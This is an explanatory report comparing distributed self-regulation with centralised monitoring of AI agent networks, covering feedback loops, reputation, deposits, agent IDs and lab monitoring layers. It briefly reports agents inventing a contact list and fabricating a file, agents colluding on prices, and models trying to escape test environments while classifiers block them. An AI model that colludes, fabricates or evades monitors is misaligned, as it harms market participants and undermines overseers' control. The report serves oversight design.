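# Distributed self-regulation and centralised monitoring of AI agent networks

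## How agent networks go wrong, and two ways to keep them in bounds

An AI agent is an AI system that plans how to carry out a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and repeats. Most current agents combine a large language model, which plans in text, with ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. An agent network is a set of agents, with one owner or many, that use one another's outputs as inputs. Two agents can be linked by a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can open, so they may belong to the same network without communicating directly.

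A network of agents needs a kind of oversight that a single agent does not, because the harm may come from what the agents do together. One approach is distributed self-regulation, in which the agents keep the network in bounds themselves, each checking and responding to what it can observe. The other is centralised monitoring, in which a single body assesses information collected from the whole network and can intervene.

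### Safe agents, unsafe network

A network of AI agents can be unsafe even if every agent has passed a safety test, because failures can arise from how the agents interact, without a faulty agent or an outside attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy connected agents to test for behaviour that emerges when the agents interact, even after each one has passed its own evaluation.

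Suppose 1,000 agents share a service that can handle 5,000 requests a second, and a rule allows each agent at most 10. Every agent can obey the rule while the group sends 10,000, and checking any single agent would not reveal the overload. A limit of 5 would prevent this, but whoever sets it has to know how many agents there are, and it would waste capacity whenever most of them were idle.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how the pattern of connections among language models affects safety, makes a much stronger claim. It describes systems whose outputs changed greatly when the models worked in a different order, early judgements that spread through a group whether or not they were correct, and systems that met fairness targets by giving up on the task. It concludes that training individual models to behave as intended, known as alignment, is the wrong focus. That probably goes too far. *Risks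 and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, cites an experiment by Barrak on a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic). A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Better agents therefore improve a network, but they don't guarantee that it is safe.

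*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, traces the risks of agent networks to incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and to the structure of the network, which can let one failure set off others. The simplest structural failure is an error that spreads from agent to agent, and Reid and colleagues describe a real case. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, then asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. This was about as harmless as anything an agent can do, but every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for the list for four days, while humans repeatedly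 told them there was nothing to find.

Agents can collude without any of them making an error. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical market in which several sellers each tell an agent to maximise profit. Each agent learns that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level without the agents exchanging any messages. Something close to this has happened with simpler software. Assad and colleagues, whose work the Gradient Institute team cites, found that when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors. The algorithms had no channel for communicating. For language-model agents, the evidence of price collusion so far comes from simulations.

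The clearest recent case of overload comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) reviews the company's account of an outage on 17 August that lasted almost eight hours. A new peak in traffic saturated part of the network, and logins began to fail. A bug in a popular code editor then made copies of the editor repeat their failed requests in a loop, and traffic to one service rose from its normal 7,000–9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000. Retrying after a failure usually makes a system more reliable, but here it kept the service overloaded until engineers blocked the requests centrally and gradually let them back in.

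GitHub traced the outage to the traffic peak and a misconfigured scaling policy, and it attributed the flood of repeated requests to the bug in the editor. None of these causes was a decision by an AI agent, so the case illustrates the mechanism but gives little indication of how often agents will trigger it. Agents do already add to the load, however. According to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*, GitHub set out in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 had concluded it needed to plan for a thirtyfold expansion.

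### Feedback loops and the four jobs of oversight

The retries at GitHub formed a feedback loop, a cycle in which something measures a system's state and the measurement changes what the system does next. A familiar example is a thermostat, which reduces each departure from a set temperature. It measures the temperature of a room and turns the heater on if the room is colder than the setting. As the room warms, the thermostat measures again, and it turns the heater off when the room reaches the set temperature.

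If a thermostat is wired backwards, so that a hot room turns the heater on, the same parts drive the temperature away from the target. GitHub's retries worked this way, because failures produced more requests, which increased the load and caused more failures. A correctly wired loop can also go wrong if the delay between a deviation and the response to it is too long. With a slow sensor, the heater stays on after the room is warm and off after it has cooled, so the temperature swings back and forth around the setting.

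It helps to split the oversight of an agent network into four jobs: detecting a deviation, judging whether it breaks a rule or only looks odd, intervening, and revising the rules. A thermostat does the first three when it senses the room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Whoever turns the dial does the fourth. Different bodies can do these jobs because each job requires different resources. Detection requires information, for instance, while intervention requires some power over the agent concerned, and a body may easily have one without the other.

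Each of the four jobs can be done locally or centrally. A block of flats, for example, might have an independent thermostat in every room, sensors in every room that report to a control desk in the basement, or room thermostats that the landlord has locked to a range of 17 to 21 degrees. With two options for each job, there are sixteen possible arrangements. Distributed self-regulation, with all four jobs local, and centralised monitoring, with all four central, are the ends of a range, and the other fourteen arrangements are mixed designs. More mixed designs are possible because a job can be done at both levels at once.

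In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, Caldeira and Banerjee (2025) built and compared three points on this range: a single coordinator, controls inside each agent, and a hybrid of global oversight and local independence. Local controls made the agents' reasoning easier to follow, but the extra checks and retries lengthened running times. The central and hybrid versions produced answers of similar quality and ran much more efficiently. This is useful evidence that the placement of controls affects efficiency. It is weak evidence about safety, because the agents were working together to answer questions, and measures such as helpfulness, transparency and running time don't show how a design copes with an agent that cheats.

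### A marketplace of 1,000 agents

Cheating is easier to picture in an online marketplace, where many companies might run a total of 1,000 buying and selling agents. The buying agents compare offers, negotiate and pay, while the selling agents set prices and promise delivery. Any two agents may deal with each other, so there are 499,500 possible pairs. No company can look inside another company's agents.

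Such a marketplace is somewhat ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and that customer-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits. Several parts of the marketplace do exist, though. Major retailers run systems that adjust prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an AI agent to complete purchases for them through Mastercard.

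The marketplace could place all four jobs with the agents and the companies behind them, or all four with its operator.

| Job | Self-regulating version | Centrally monitored version |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Each agent checks its own deals: whether the goods arrived, and whether the price matched the offer | The operator collects every offer, message and payment and searches them for patterns |
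| Judging | Trading partners rate each other, and the ratings add up to a reputation | One body applies one rulebook to every case |
| Intervening | Agents refuse or limit trade with badly rated partners | The operator freezes payments, fines or suspends agents, or halts trading |
| Revising the rules | Companies adjust their own agents' limits or agree on new common ones | The operator rewrites the rulebook for everyone |

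Suppose a selling agent takes payment for printers it does not have. In the self-regulating version, the first buyers receive nothing and post bad ratings. Other buying agents read the ratings and stop paying this seller in advance. The lost trade is the sanction, or penalty for breaking a rule. This requires no central authority, but a few buyers lose money before the ratings fall. In the centrally monitored version, the operator's software finds thirty payments to one seller and no shipping records, someone reviews the case, and the operator suspends the account. This could happen before any buyer complains, but only if the operator has access to shipping records and the reviewer is not overloaded with other cases.

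Some tools, such as circuit breakers, work with either approach. A circuit breaker automatically slows or halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. One company might program its buying agent to stop purchasing if a price jumps by a fifth within an hour, and the market's operator might use the same threshold to halt the whole market.

### Who governs the whole

The options for placing the four jobs depend on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings, according to the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

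Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, for example when an insurer runs its own chain of agents to process claims. It can inspect, change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations share rules that they negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediating party. Each organisation still governs its own agents, and the shared rules cover what passes between organisations. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparts over public infrastructure, and no one governs the whole network. Common standards apply only to those who choose to adopt them.

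The marketplace belongs to the federated setting. Its operator can set the terms of participation and suspend accounts, but it cannot reprogram a company's agent. Organisations can also move from one setting to another without noticing. A firm that builds a customer-service agent for human customers may think of it as a purely internal system, but once a customer sends their own agent, the network includes an agent that the firm does not govern.

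Who has authority over a network only partly determines who checks its agents. An organisation that owns every agent may still leave them to check one another, and a marketplace operator may watch everything or almost nothing. The open setting allows fewer options because no platform sits between the agents. As Reid and colleagues point out, this means that by default there is no place from which to monitor the whole population and no operator to do it. A law or agreement would first have to create a central monitor.

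### Three positions and five questions

Advocates of self-regulation hold that the agents in a network should detect and correct deviations themselves, since they are already present wherever something goes wrong. Advocates of central monitoring hold that some harms are visible only across the whole network, and that stopping them requires a body with power over every agent. Advocates of a mixed design would leave fast and routine corrections to local checks and give the central body anything that requires a view of the whole network or the power to compel agents.

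Few people defend purely distributed or purely centralised control. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the purely distributed position. It argues that control "can no longer rely on centralized monitoring" and should become "distributed resilience", a network's capacity to absorb and correct deviations through its own communication. But it still gives supervising agents a role, provided that they have separate powers and draw on different signals.

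The positions differ on five questions. The first is speed, or whether a response arrives before the damage has spread. The second is visibility, because an agent has the details of its own deals while a monitor has the totals, and a harm may be obvious from one and absent from the other. The third is whether checkers share a blind spot, a kind of case they all miss for the same reason, since adding more checkers would then help little. The fourth is whether members of a coalition, a group of agents acting together against the rules, will police one another, and whether the coalition could take over the ratings or even the monitor. The fifth is accountability, or who answers for harm to which hundreds of agents each contributed a little, and who has the power to put it right.

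## The case for letting the network regulate itself

Central monitoring requires a network that the monitor can observe, that stays much the same between inspections, and in which it is clear who is responsible for what. Bisconti and colleagues argue that networks of language models meet none of these conditions. Each output changes the context in which the next model works, so the network keeps changing. The agents often exchange free-form text, and its meaning can drift as they paraphrase one another, so even someone with a complete log of the messages may not know what they meant. Human overseers keep their formal authority, but they exercise it late and indirectly.

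Bisconti and colleagues would therefore build the checks into the network. In their design, Institutional AI, agents look for drift in one another's behaviour, propose rule changes, and give less weight to peers that break the rules. They offer no experiments, and they present the design as an extension of human supervision that can partly correct behaviour when outsiders can't act fast enough.

Rahul Chandel, an engineer, gives an example of that delay in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM. His team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, and every new algorithm set off weeks of legal and compliance review. He proposes writing the rules into the software. One reader objected that this was like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules,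 and that the software would stop and call a human whenever the stakes were high. He would therefore move two of the four jobs of oversight, detection and routine intervention, into the system and leave a third, rule-making, to people.

### Three older arguments

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could have the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of that knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. A central board would receive it as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

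That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's answer was that prices provide this information. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and buyers everywhere use less tin, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce. A network of agents would need a similar signal of trustworthiness, and reputation is the usual candidate.

Hayek's argument applies only partly to AI agents. A buying agent may know that one seller's deliveries are late because of a port closure, while the marketplace operator sees only a count of late deliveries. But most of an AI agent's knowledge exists as text and logs, which the operator could in principle copy, unlike the knowledge of Hayek's human shipping agent.

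The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the limits of a controller a mathematical form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Picture a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response the regulator can make, and the resulting outcome in each cell. Suppose no outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator then needs a different response for every disturbance if it is to keep the outcome the same. With nine disturbances and three responses, it can't get below 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, however well it chooses. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the general rule is

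V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator can hold an outcome constant only if it has at least as many responses as there are disturbances. For example, a photographer whose twenty subjects differ in distance and light needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

The regulator's communication channels also limit it, because it has to learn which disturbance has occurred. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits, less than 6% of the 10 million he would need for complete control. The operator of a marketplace with 1,000 agents could have the same problem, while an agent that watches only its own deals has far less to take in.

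*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) objects that Ashby's law is a limited tautology, and that designers who treat it as a general truth may miss good options. The objection has force here because the law assumes that no response produces the same outcome for two disturbances, and many real controls violate that assumption. Suspending an account, for example, stops a fraud, a runaway bidding war or a flood of requests. Ashby allowed for such cases. If each outcome can appear k times in a column of his table, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log k. His law is a good reason to distrust a centre with few responses and a narrow channel, but it doesn't rule out a centre with many responses and a wide channel.

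Hayek and Ashby give reasons why a centre might fail, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence that the people in a system can succeed without one. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, and coded the few that recorded enough detail. Of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a larger share than among the government-run systems in the set. In the arrangements that lasted, the users, or people answerable to them, checked how much each user took. Sanctions started very low and rose with repeated violations. Ostrom's team found no case of a "grim trigger", where a single breach ends cooperation for good, although game theorists had often assumed that cooperation depends on one. Mild first penalties make sense for software agents because an apparent breach will often be a mistake.

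The arrangements that lasted had clear boundaries between users and outsiders, and governments recognised the users' right to make rules. Where people did not know one another and could not communicate, they tended to overuse the resource, much as the pessimistic theory predicted. A marketplace that controls who may join can probably meet Ostrom's conditions, but an open network, where agents deal with strangers who may leave at any time, looks much more like the cases that failed.

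### Sharing a link without a controller

Internet congestion control is a working example of self-regulation among machines. Computers sharing a link each set their own sending rate, without a central controller, by checking whether their data arrives. Each one speeds up gradually while its data gets through and slows down sharply when data goes missing, which usually means the link is overloaded.

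Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 100. Each adds 1 to its rate every round and halves it when the combined rate reaches 100. They start at 10 and 70. After ten rounds they are at 20 and 80, the link overloads, and they drop to 10 and 40. From then on, the link overloads every 25 rounds.

| Round of overload | Rates before halving | Rates after halving | Gap after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
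| 10 | 20 and 80 | 10 and 40 | 30 |
| 35 | 35 and 65 | 17.5 and 32.5 | 15 |
| 60 | 42.5 and 57.5 | 21.25 and 28.75 | 7.5 |
| 85 | 46.25 and 53.75 | 23.1 and 26.9 | 3.75 |

The rates converge because the gap between them stays the same when both senders add 1, but halves when both halve their rates. After six overloads the gap is below 1, and both senders then repeatedly climb from about 25 to about 50 and drop back. Neither sender ever has information about the other's rate or how many other senders there are.

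With this rule, the 1,000 agents sharing a service that can handle 5,000 requests a second would not need a fixed limit. Each would climb to about 5 requests a second before backing off if all of them were active, or to about 8 if only 600 were, without anyone counting them. However, the rule leaves some capacity unused. In the example, the combined rate swings between 50 and 100, so on average a quarter of the link is idle.

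The scheme depends on every sender slowing down when the link overloads. Suppose both senders start at 25, and one never halves its rate. After 25 rounds they reach 50 each, and the link overloads. The honest sender drops to 25 while the other keeps increasing from 50, so the next overload comes sooner, and again only the honest sender slows down. Within another 35 rounds, the cheat is sending at 85 and the honest sender at just over 8. If both had cheated, the link would have stayed overloaded, as GitHub's service did while editors kept repeating their failed requests.

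The rule itself includes no penalty for breaking it. Most computers on the internet comply because the rule comes with their standard networking software and their owners have little reason to change it. A company that tunes its agents to beat rivals has a reason to break the rule.

### Peer reports and the cost of punishment

The honest sender in this example can't tell who is cheating and has nothing to threaten the cheat with. Peer reporting is meant to solve both problems. An agent that has interacted with a cheat tells the others, who then refuse to help the cheat or trade with it.

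Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with language-model agents, each instructed to maximise its own long-term gain. In their main game, each round pairs two agents, and one of them, the donor, can give up some of its own payoff to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but it can broadcast a message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from approval to strong criticism. In the next round, the donor becomes a recipient, and its new partner can read the messages before deciding whether to help.

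An agent complies in this game because it will soon need help itself. Suppose a donor loses c by giving, the recipient gains b, and an agent values a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. A donor can expect a gift in return that is worth γb to it now, so giving is worthwhile if γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. If a donor loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, an agent only has to value the next round a fifth as much as the present one. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under this condition. Universal refusal is also stable, so the theory doesn't determine which will emerge.

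In the experiments, cooperation usually emerged. The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never gave anything without messages, but gave in 69% to 100% of rounds when they could exchange them. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents shared a convention for what the numbers meant.

Messages did little for the reasoning models when the game had a known last round. Nobody can punish a refusal in the last round, so a self-interested agent refuses then. It therefore has nothing to lose by refusing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent whose owner will switch it off after one job is in a similar position, unless a bad report also counts against the owner.

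Punishing is also harder outside this game, because the punisher normally loses something by it. A buying agent that shuns a dishonest seller may have to pay more elsewhere, while every buyer benefits if the seller reforms. Each buyer would therefore rather leave the punishing to others. Ostrom and two colleagues studied this problem with people who shared a resource and could pay a fee to fine one another. The participants issued far more fines than theory predicted, mostly to those who took too much. The fines raised the group's gross earnings but cost more than they gained, and some looked like revenge by people who had been fined. Groups that first discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines did much better, earning about 90% of the possible maximum after fines.

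One reply is to rely on punishments that take almost nothing from the punisher, such as criticism, which hurts because other agents act on it. In the donation game, those other agents also lose nothing by acting, since a donor that refuses to help a cheat keeps what it would have given. In trade, however, an agent that refuses a deal usually gives up a profit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents will punish when they lose nothing by it, but little evidence that they will do so at a loss. The difference between the game and trade may be smaller than it looks, because a buyer that avoids a seller with a bad record is also protecting itself.

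Reports that take little effort to submit are also easy to fake. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent keeps its own table of how reliable its peers are. It combines its own observations with other agents' reports, weighted so that the reports can adjust its first-hand evidence but not overwhelm it. This protects agents that have dealt with a peer before, but an agent meeting that peer for the first time has only the reports to rely on.

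### Reputation and disposable identities

A reputation system collects peer reports into a record that new partners can consult. Sellers behave well to keep the business that a good record brings. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes keeping separate records for different contexts for agents that write and review software, so that an agent could not use a good record at simple fixes to get hired for a security audit.

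*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. It describes a reputation by its score and by how much evidence supports it, since a near-perfect rating from three deals is worth less than the same rating from 3,000. A better-supported score brings the agent more business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes what customers have entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

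Suppose a seller handles 100 of trade per period and keeps a fee of 5. It could steal 80 and start again under a new name at a cost of 5. Cheating would bring in 75 this period and honesty 5, so the seller gains from honesty only if it would earn at least 70 more in future under its old name than under a new one, which is fourteen periods of fees. If it could win back all its business within five periods, it would lose at most 25 in fees, so cheating would leave it at least 45 better off.

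A good reputation therefore tempts an agent to cheat as well as restraining it. Gatta and colleagues point out that the trade that makes a reputation worth keeping is also what the agent can steal. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly a cheat can rebuild its reputation, so identities that are easy to create are the weak point of the approach.

On some of the newest infrastructure, identities are very easy to create. ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a permanent identifier to which customers can attach public feedback. The standard doesn't tie the identifier to a company or person, so an owner can abandon one agent and register another. An owner could also register fifty agents and have them praise one another. Counting only ratings that come with a payment would help a little, but an owner whose agents pay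 each other gets most of the money back.

One proposed reply is to trust newcomers with very little, so that a fresh identity is worth almost nothing. This penalises honest newcomers as well as cheats, and *AgentReputation* lists starting without a record among the problems it leaves open. Another is to give agents IDs that can be traced to whoever is responsible for them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), a summary of discussions at a research retreat, recommends agent IDs alongside ways for agents to respond to violations without a central authority. Such IDs make a bad record much harder to escape, but someone has to issue them and check who is behind each agent, which is difficult to leave to the agents themselves.

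### Deposits

A deposit makes cheating expensive even for an agent with no reputation to lose. The agent puts up money in proportion to the trade it handles and forfeits it for misconduct. The seller in the example could steal 80 from 100 of trade, so a large enough deposit would make stealing unprofitable even if the seller could return under a new name.

Gatta and colleagues derive how large the deposit would have to be. Let θ be the share of trade an agent can steal, f its fee per unit of trade, R the cost of starting again, v the largest volume of trade it can attract, and a the cost per period of tying up one unit of money. The immediate gain from cheating disappears, even at the largest volume, when the deposit per unit of trade reaches about

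(θ − f − R/v) / (1 − a).

For the seller in the example, θ is 0.8, f is 0.05, R is 5 and v is 100. If tying up money costs 2% per period, the deposit is 0.70/0.98, or about 71% of the trade the seller handles.

An honest seller has to put up this deposit too, and tying up the money would cost it about 1.4 per period, more than a quarter of its fee of 5. Gatta and colleagues add that a larger deposit can reduce the effort an honest agent puts into its work. The deposit could be smaller than the formula implies, because the formula covers only the present period and a seller with a good reputation also has future business to lose. But the formula also leaves out what the seller saves by not doing the work properly, which makes cheating a little more attractive. The system could lower the cost to honest agents by paying interest on deposits.

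Someone also has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. Software can settle simple cases, such as whether a file arrived before a deadline, but it can't easily assess the quality of a report. Under ERC-8183, a related standard proposed in February 2026, the customer pays in advance, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the agent or back to the customer. An evaluator could also decide who keeps a deposit, but the agents would need a reason to trust the evaluator.

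### When careful agents lose business

Competition can make ordinary caution unprofitable, even in a network that uses reputation and deposits to discourage cheating. A buying agent that checks shipping records and asks a human before each large payment is slower and more expensive than one that does neither. If customers choose the faster agents, the careful ones lose business, and their owners face pressure to drop the checks. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects companies to gain a competitive advantage by overseeing their agents less, which would undermine efforts to maintain oversight.

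*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, tries to reverse this by making good conduct profitable. An agent that does honest work receives a good assessment, which raises its reputation. A higher reputation increases its pay for each job and qualifies it for more valuable ones, and the agent can invest the extra income in doing better work. Agents can't buy, sell or transfer reputation, so a careless agent can't use its wealth to get a better one. Separate regulatory agents make the assessments, so the design doesn't rely on customers to notice which agents have been careful.

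Customers mostly reward care that benefits them. A buyer can tell whether its printers arrived, and may well pay more for a seller that always delivers. It has much less reason to pay extra for a seller that slows its requests when a shared service is busy, or that declines to follow its rivals' price rises in a market where the buyer doesn't shop. Ratings from trading partners can make honest dealing profitable, but they give an agent little reward for protecting everyone else.

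## The case for a central monitor

Advocates of central monitoring argue that no participant in an agent network has much reason to protect the others, so one body should be given that job. That body would be able to see the whole network and stop it, and would be accountable for what happens there.

When sellers' agents learn to follow one another's price rises, each company can read its own agent's complete log and find nothing wrong, because the harm depends on the other sellers doing the same. The companies also profit from the higher prices, so they have little reason to look further. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap, where an organisation can observe everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they contribute to. They would close it by combining data from all participants.

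The gap already matters in cybersecurity. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a September 2025 attack on about thirty organisations. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Each target could observe only the intrusion into its own systems, but Anthropic ran the model used against all of them and detected the campaign. In another attack, on Mexican government bodies and water utilities, the attackers combined Claude with OpenAI's models, so neither company's records would have covered the whole operation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that no single observation point will have enough data if attackers keep dividing their work between models. They propose an exchange where model providers and cloud companies would pool their warnings, though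 this, like any central monitor, would be limited by the data that others send it.

Information is also of little use without the power to act on it. Suppose one energy supplier cuts its price slightly, and thousands of buying agents switch to it within minutes. The supplier then raises its price, the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, and the cycle repeats. Reid and colleagues use a case like this to explain how agents that decide separately can destabilise a market by reacting to the same signal. A household that noticed the problem could stop its own agent, but it would miss the low price, and the cycle would continue unless everyone's agents were paused.

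A central monitor could provide some accountability for harms that result from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues point out that investigators can attribute such a harm only to the whole set of agents involved, and dividing the blame among hundreds of companies holds almost nobody accountable. If an operator has a duty to watch the network, people can at least ask why it did not act sooner, although it could abuse the powers that come with that duty.

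The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026), a memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, recommends ways to address these concerns. It calls for standard agent IDs and model registries, tests of how agents behave with other systems, and continuous monitoring with automatic containment. It also recommends reporting incidents before they spread, and using liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward good behaviour. *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the foundation's outline of a seminar on the memo, leaves open who should do what. Several bodies could share the work, but IDs and incident reports are most useful if someone can search them together.

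### Ships, aircraft and agents

Supporters of central monitoring often compare agents with ships or aircraft. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, point to the system that tracks a ship's position, speed, ownership and past routes. They want registries, unique IDs and central incident reporting to make agents similarly visible. In their view, assuming that agents will interact safely is as misguided as expecting thousands of unregulated ships to organise safe shipping lanes by themselves.

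The writer Calum Chace (2026) argues in *We're flying blind on agents* that companies are building up a fleet of agents without any air traffic control. Several kinds of organisation hold some of the data on these agents, but nobody combines it. AI laboratories record their own models' traffic, but must infer from it where one agent ends and the next begins. Cloud companies can count the agents registered on their platforms, but miss any that call a model directly. An agent run on someone's own hardware with a freely downloadable model appears in neither set of records.

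The comparisons with aviation and shipping support different designs. Air traffic controllers give pilots instructions about height and direction, and pilots normally follow them. At sea, crews mostly avoid collisions themselves, using shared rules and the tracking signals of nearby ships. Shipping is a precedent for central registration and shared information, but a much weaker one for central control. Even in aviation, no single body controls everything. Reid and colleagues note that a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national control systems, which can work together because they share an international framework.

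Agents are also harder to track than ships or aircraft. A plane that switches off its transponder still shows up on radar, but an agent that doesn't identify itself may look like any other internet traffic, and its owner can start a hundred copies of it within seconds. The comparison is good evidence that rival companies and countries can agree on common tracking, but weak evidence that a monitor could find every agent.

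### From an ID to a shutdown

A central monitor needs six things in sequence: persistent identities, logging, network-wide indicators, thresholds, escalation to a person, and restriction or shutdown. For example, the operator might want to know whether twelve of the marketplace's 1,000 agents, all selling the same printer, are colluding on price.

The operator has to know which agent did what, so every agent needs an ID that stays the same across deals. Reid and colleagues recommend IDs that distinguish between running copies of the same agent and link each copy to a named owner. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a version like a car's licence plate. An owner registers an agent with an independent registry, which issues the ID. Trading partners can't learn the owner's name from the ID, but the registry can trace it to a legally responsible person or company if something goes wrong.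 For a risky deal, a partner can ask for more information, such as proof that the agent has authority to spend a large sum. In the marketplace, the registry might show that the twelve printer sellers belong to only nine companies.

Developers can copy an agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another, which they cannot do with a car. Hadfield and colleagues say that an ID system must therefore track an agent's ancestry, and must work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. Because a central registry would also hold sensitive information about agents and their owners, Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could keep the private details and release them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. Registration could begin as a voluntary scheme using existing standards, but owners who intend to cheat are unlikely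 to volunteer, so the marketplace would have to refuse unregistered agents.

Logging gives the operator a record of what each ID has done. Reid and colleagues would record agents' actions, messages, intermediate outputs and enough context to reconstruct a chain of events. With several companies involved, each would sign its own agents' records with a cryptographic key, and the shared log would reveal any later tampering. A signature shows that the company has committed itself to a record, but not that the record is true. The marketplace can check some records independently because offers and payments pass through its platform. To investigate the printer sellers, it could start with a list of their prices and the exact time of each change.

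The operator then calculates indicators for the whole network. Reid and colleagues suggest looking for synchronised price changes, bids that reinforce one another, and matching responses to supply or demand among sellers that should be independent. Suppose each of the twelve printer sellers normally raises its price in one hour out of twenty, independently of the others. The probability that at least eight raise their prices in a given hour is then about one in 60 million. Yet each seller's own record would contain only an ordinary price rise.

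A threshold determines when an indicator leads to action. If the operator investigated whenever four printer sellers raised their prices in the same hour, coincidence alone would cause about twenty investigations a year for this one product. A threshold of five would reduce that to fewer than two, but the operator would miss collusion among four sellers. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the triggers of circuit breakers on shared resources secret, so that agents can't game them. The same advice makes sense here, because sellers that knew the threshold could spread their price rises over several hours.

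When the indicator crosses the threshold, a person needs to review the case, because even a pattern that is extremely unlikely to arise by chance may have an innocent cause. If a wholesaler raised its price that morning, all twelve sellers might have passed on the cost within the hour. The reviewer needs time to check this and the authority to act on the answer. Reid and colleagues warn that people who handle too many approval requests begin to approve them by reflex. They recommend capping each reviewer's workload, slowing or pausing less important agents if cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, and adding known bad cases to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

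If the reviewer finds no innocent explanation, the operator can restrict the sellers in stages. It might allow them one price change a day, then suspend their accounts, and halt the whole market only if the problem spreads. A complete shutdown is harder because the operator can't switch off software that another company runs. An agent may also have started other agents to do parts of its job, and these can keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal to every such agent, and giving each one a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

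Restrictions may also send agents elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent without access to ordinary payment systems might turn to cryptocurrencies, which have little oversight and make payments hard to reverse. Suspension is a weaker sanction for an agent that can do the same business somewhere else than for a seller that depends on the marketplace's customers.

### What AI models do and what people keep

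AI laboratories already use much of this sequence on their own agents, and AI models do most of the reading. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own models.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. The lowest uses probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs. The next three are a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The layers are meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates.

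Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that intervenes without waiting for a human. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

The volume of agent activity has forced this change. Anthropic reports that its use of autonomous agents had grown beyond the scale traditional monitoring was built for. Even a single investigation can involve more material than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis.

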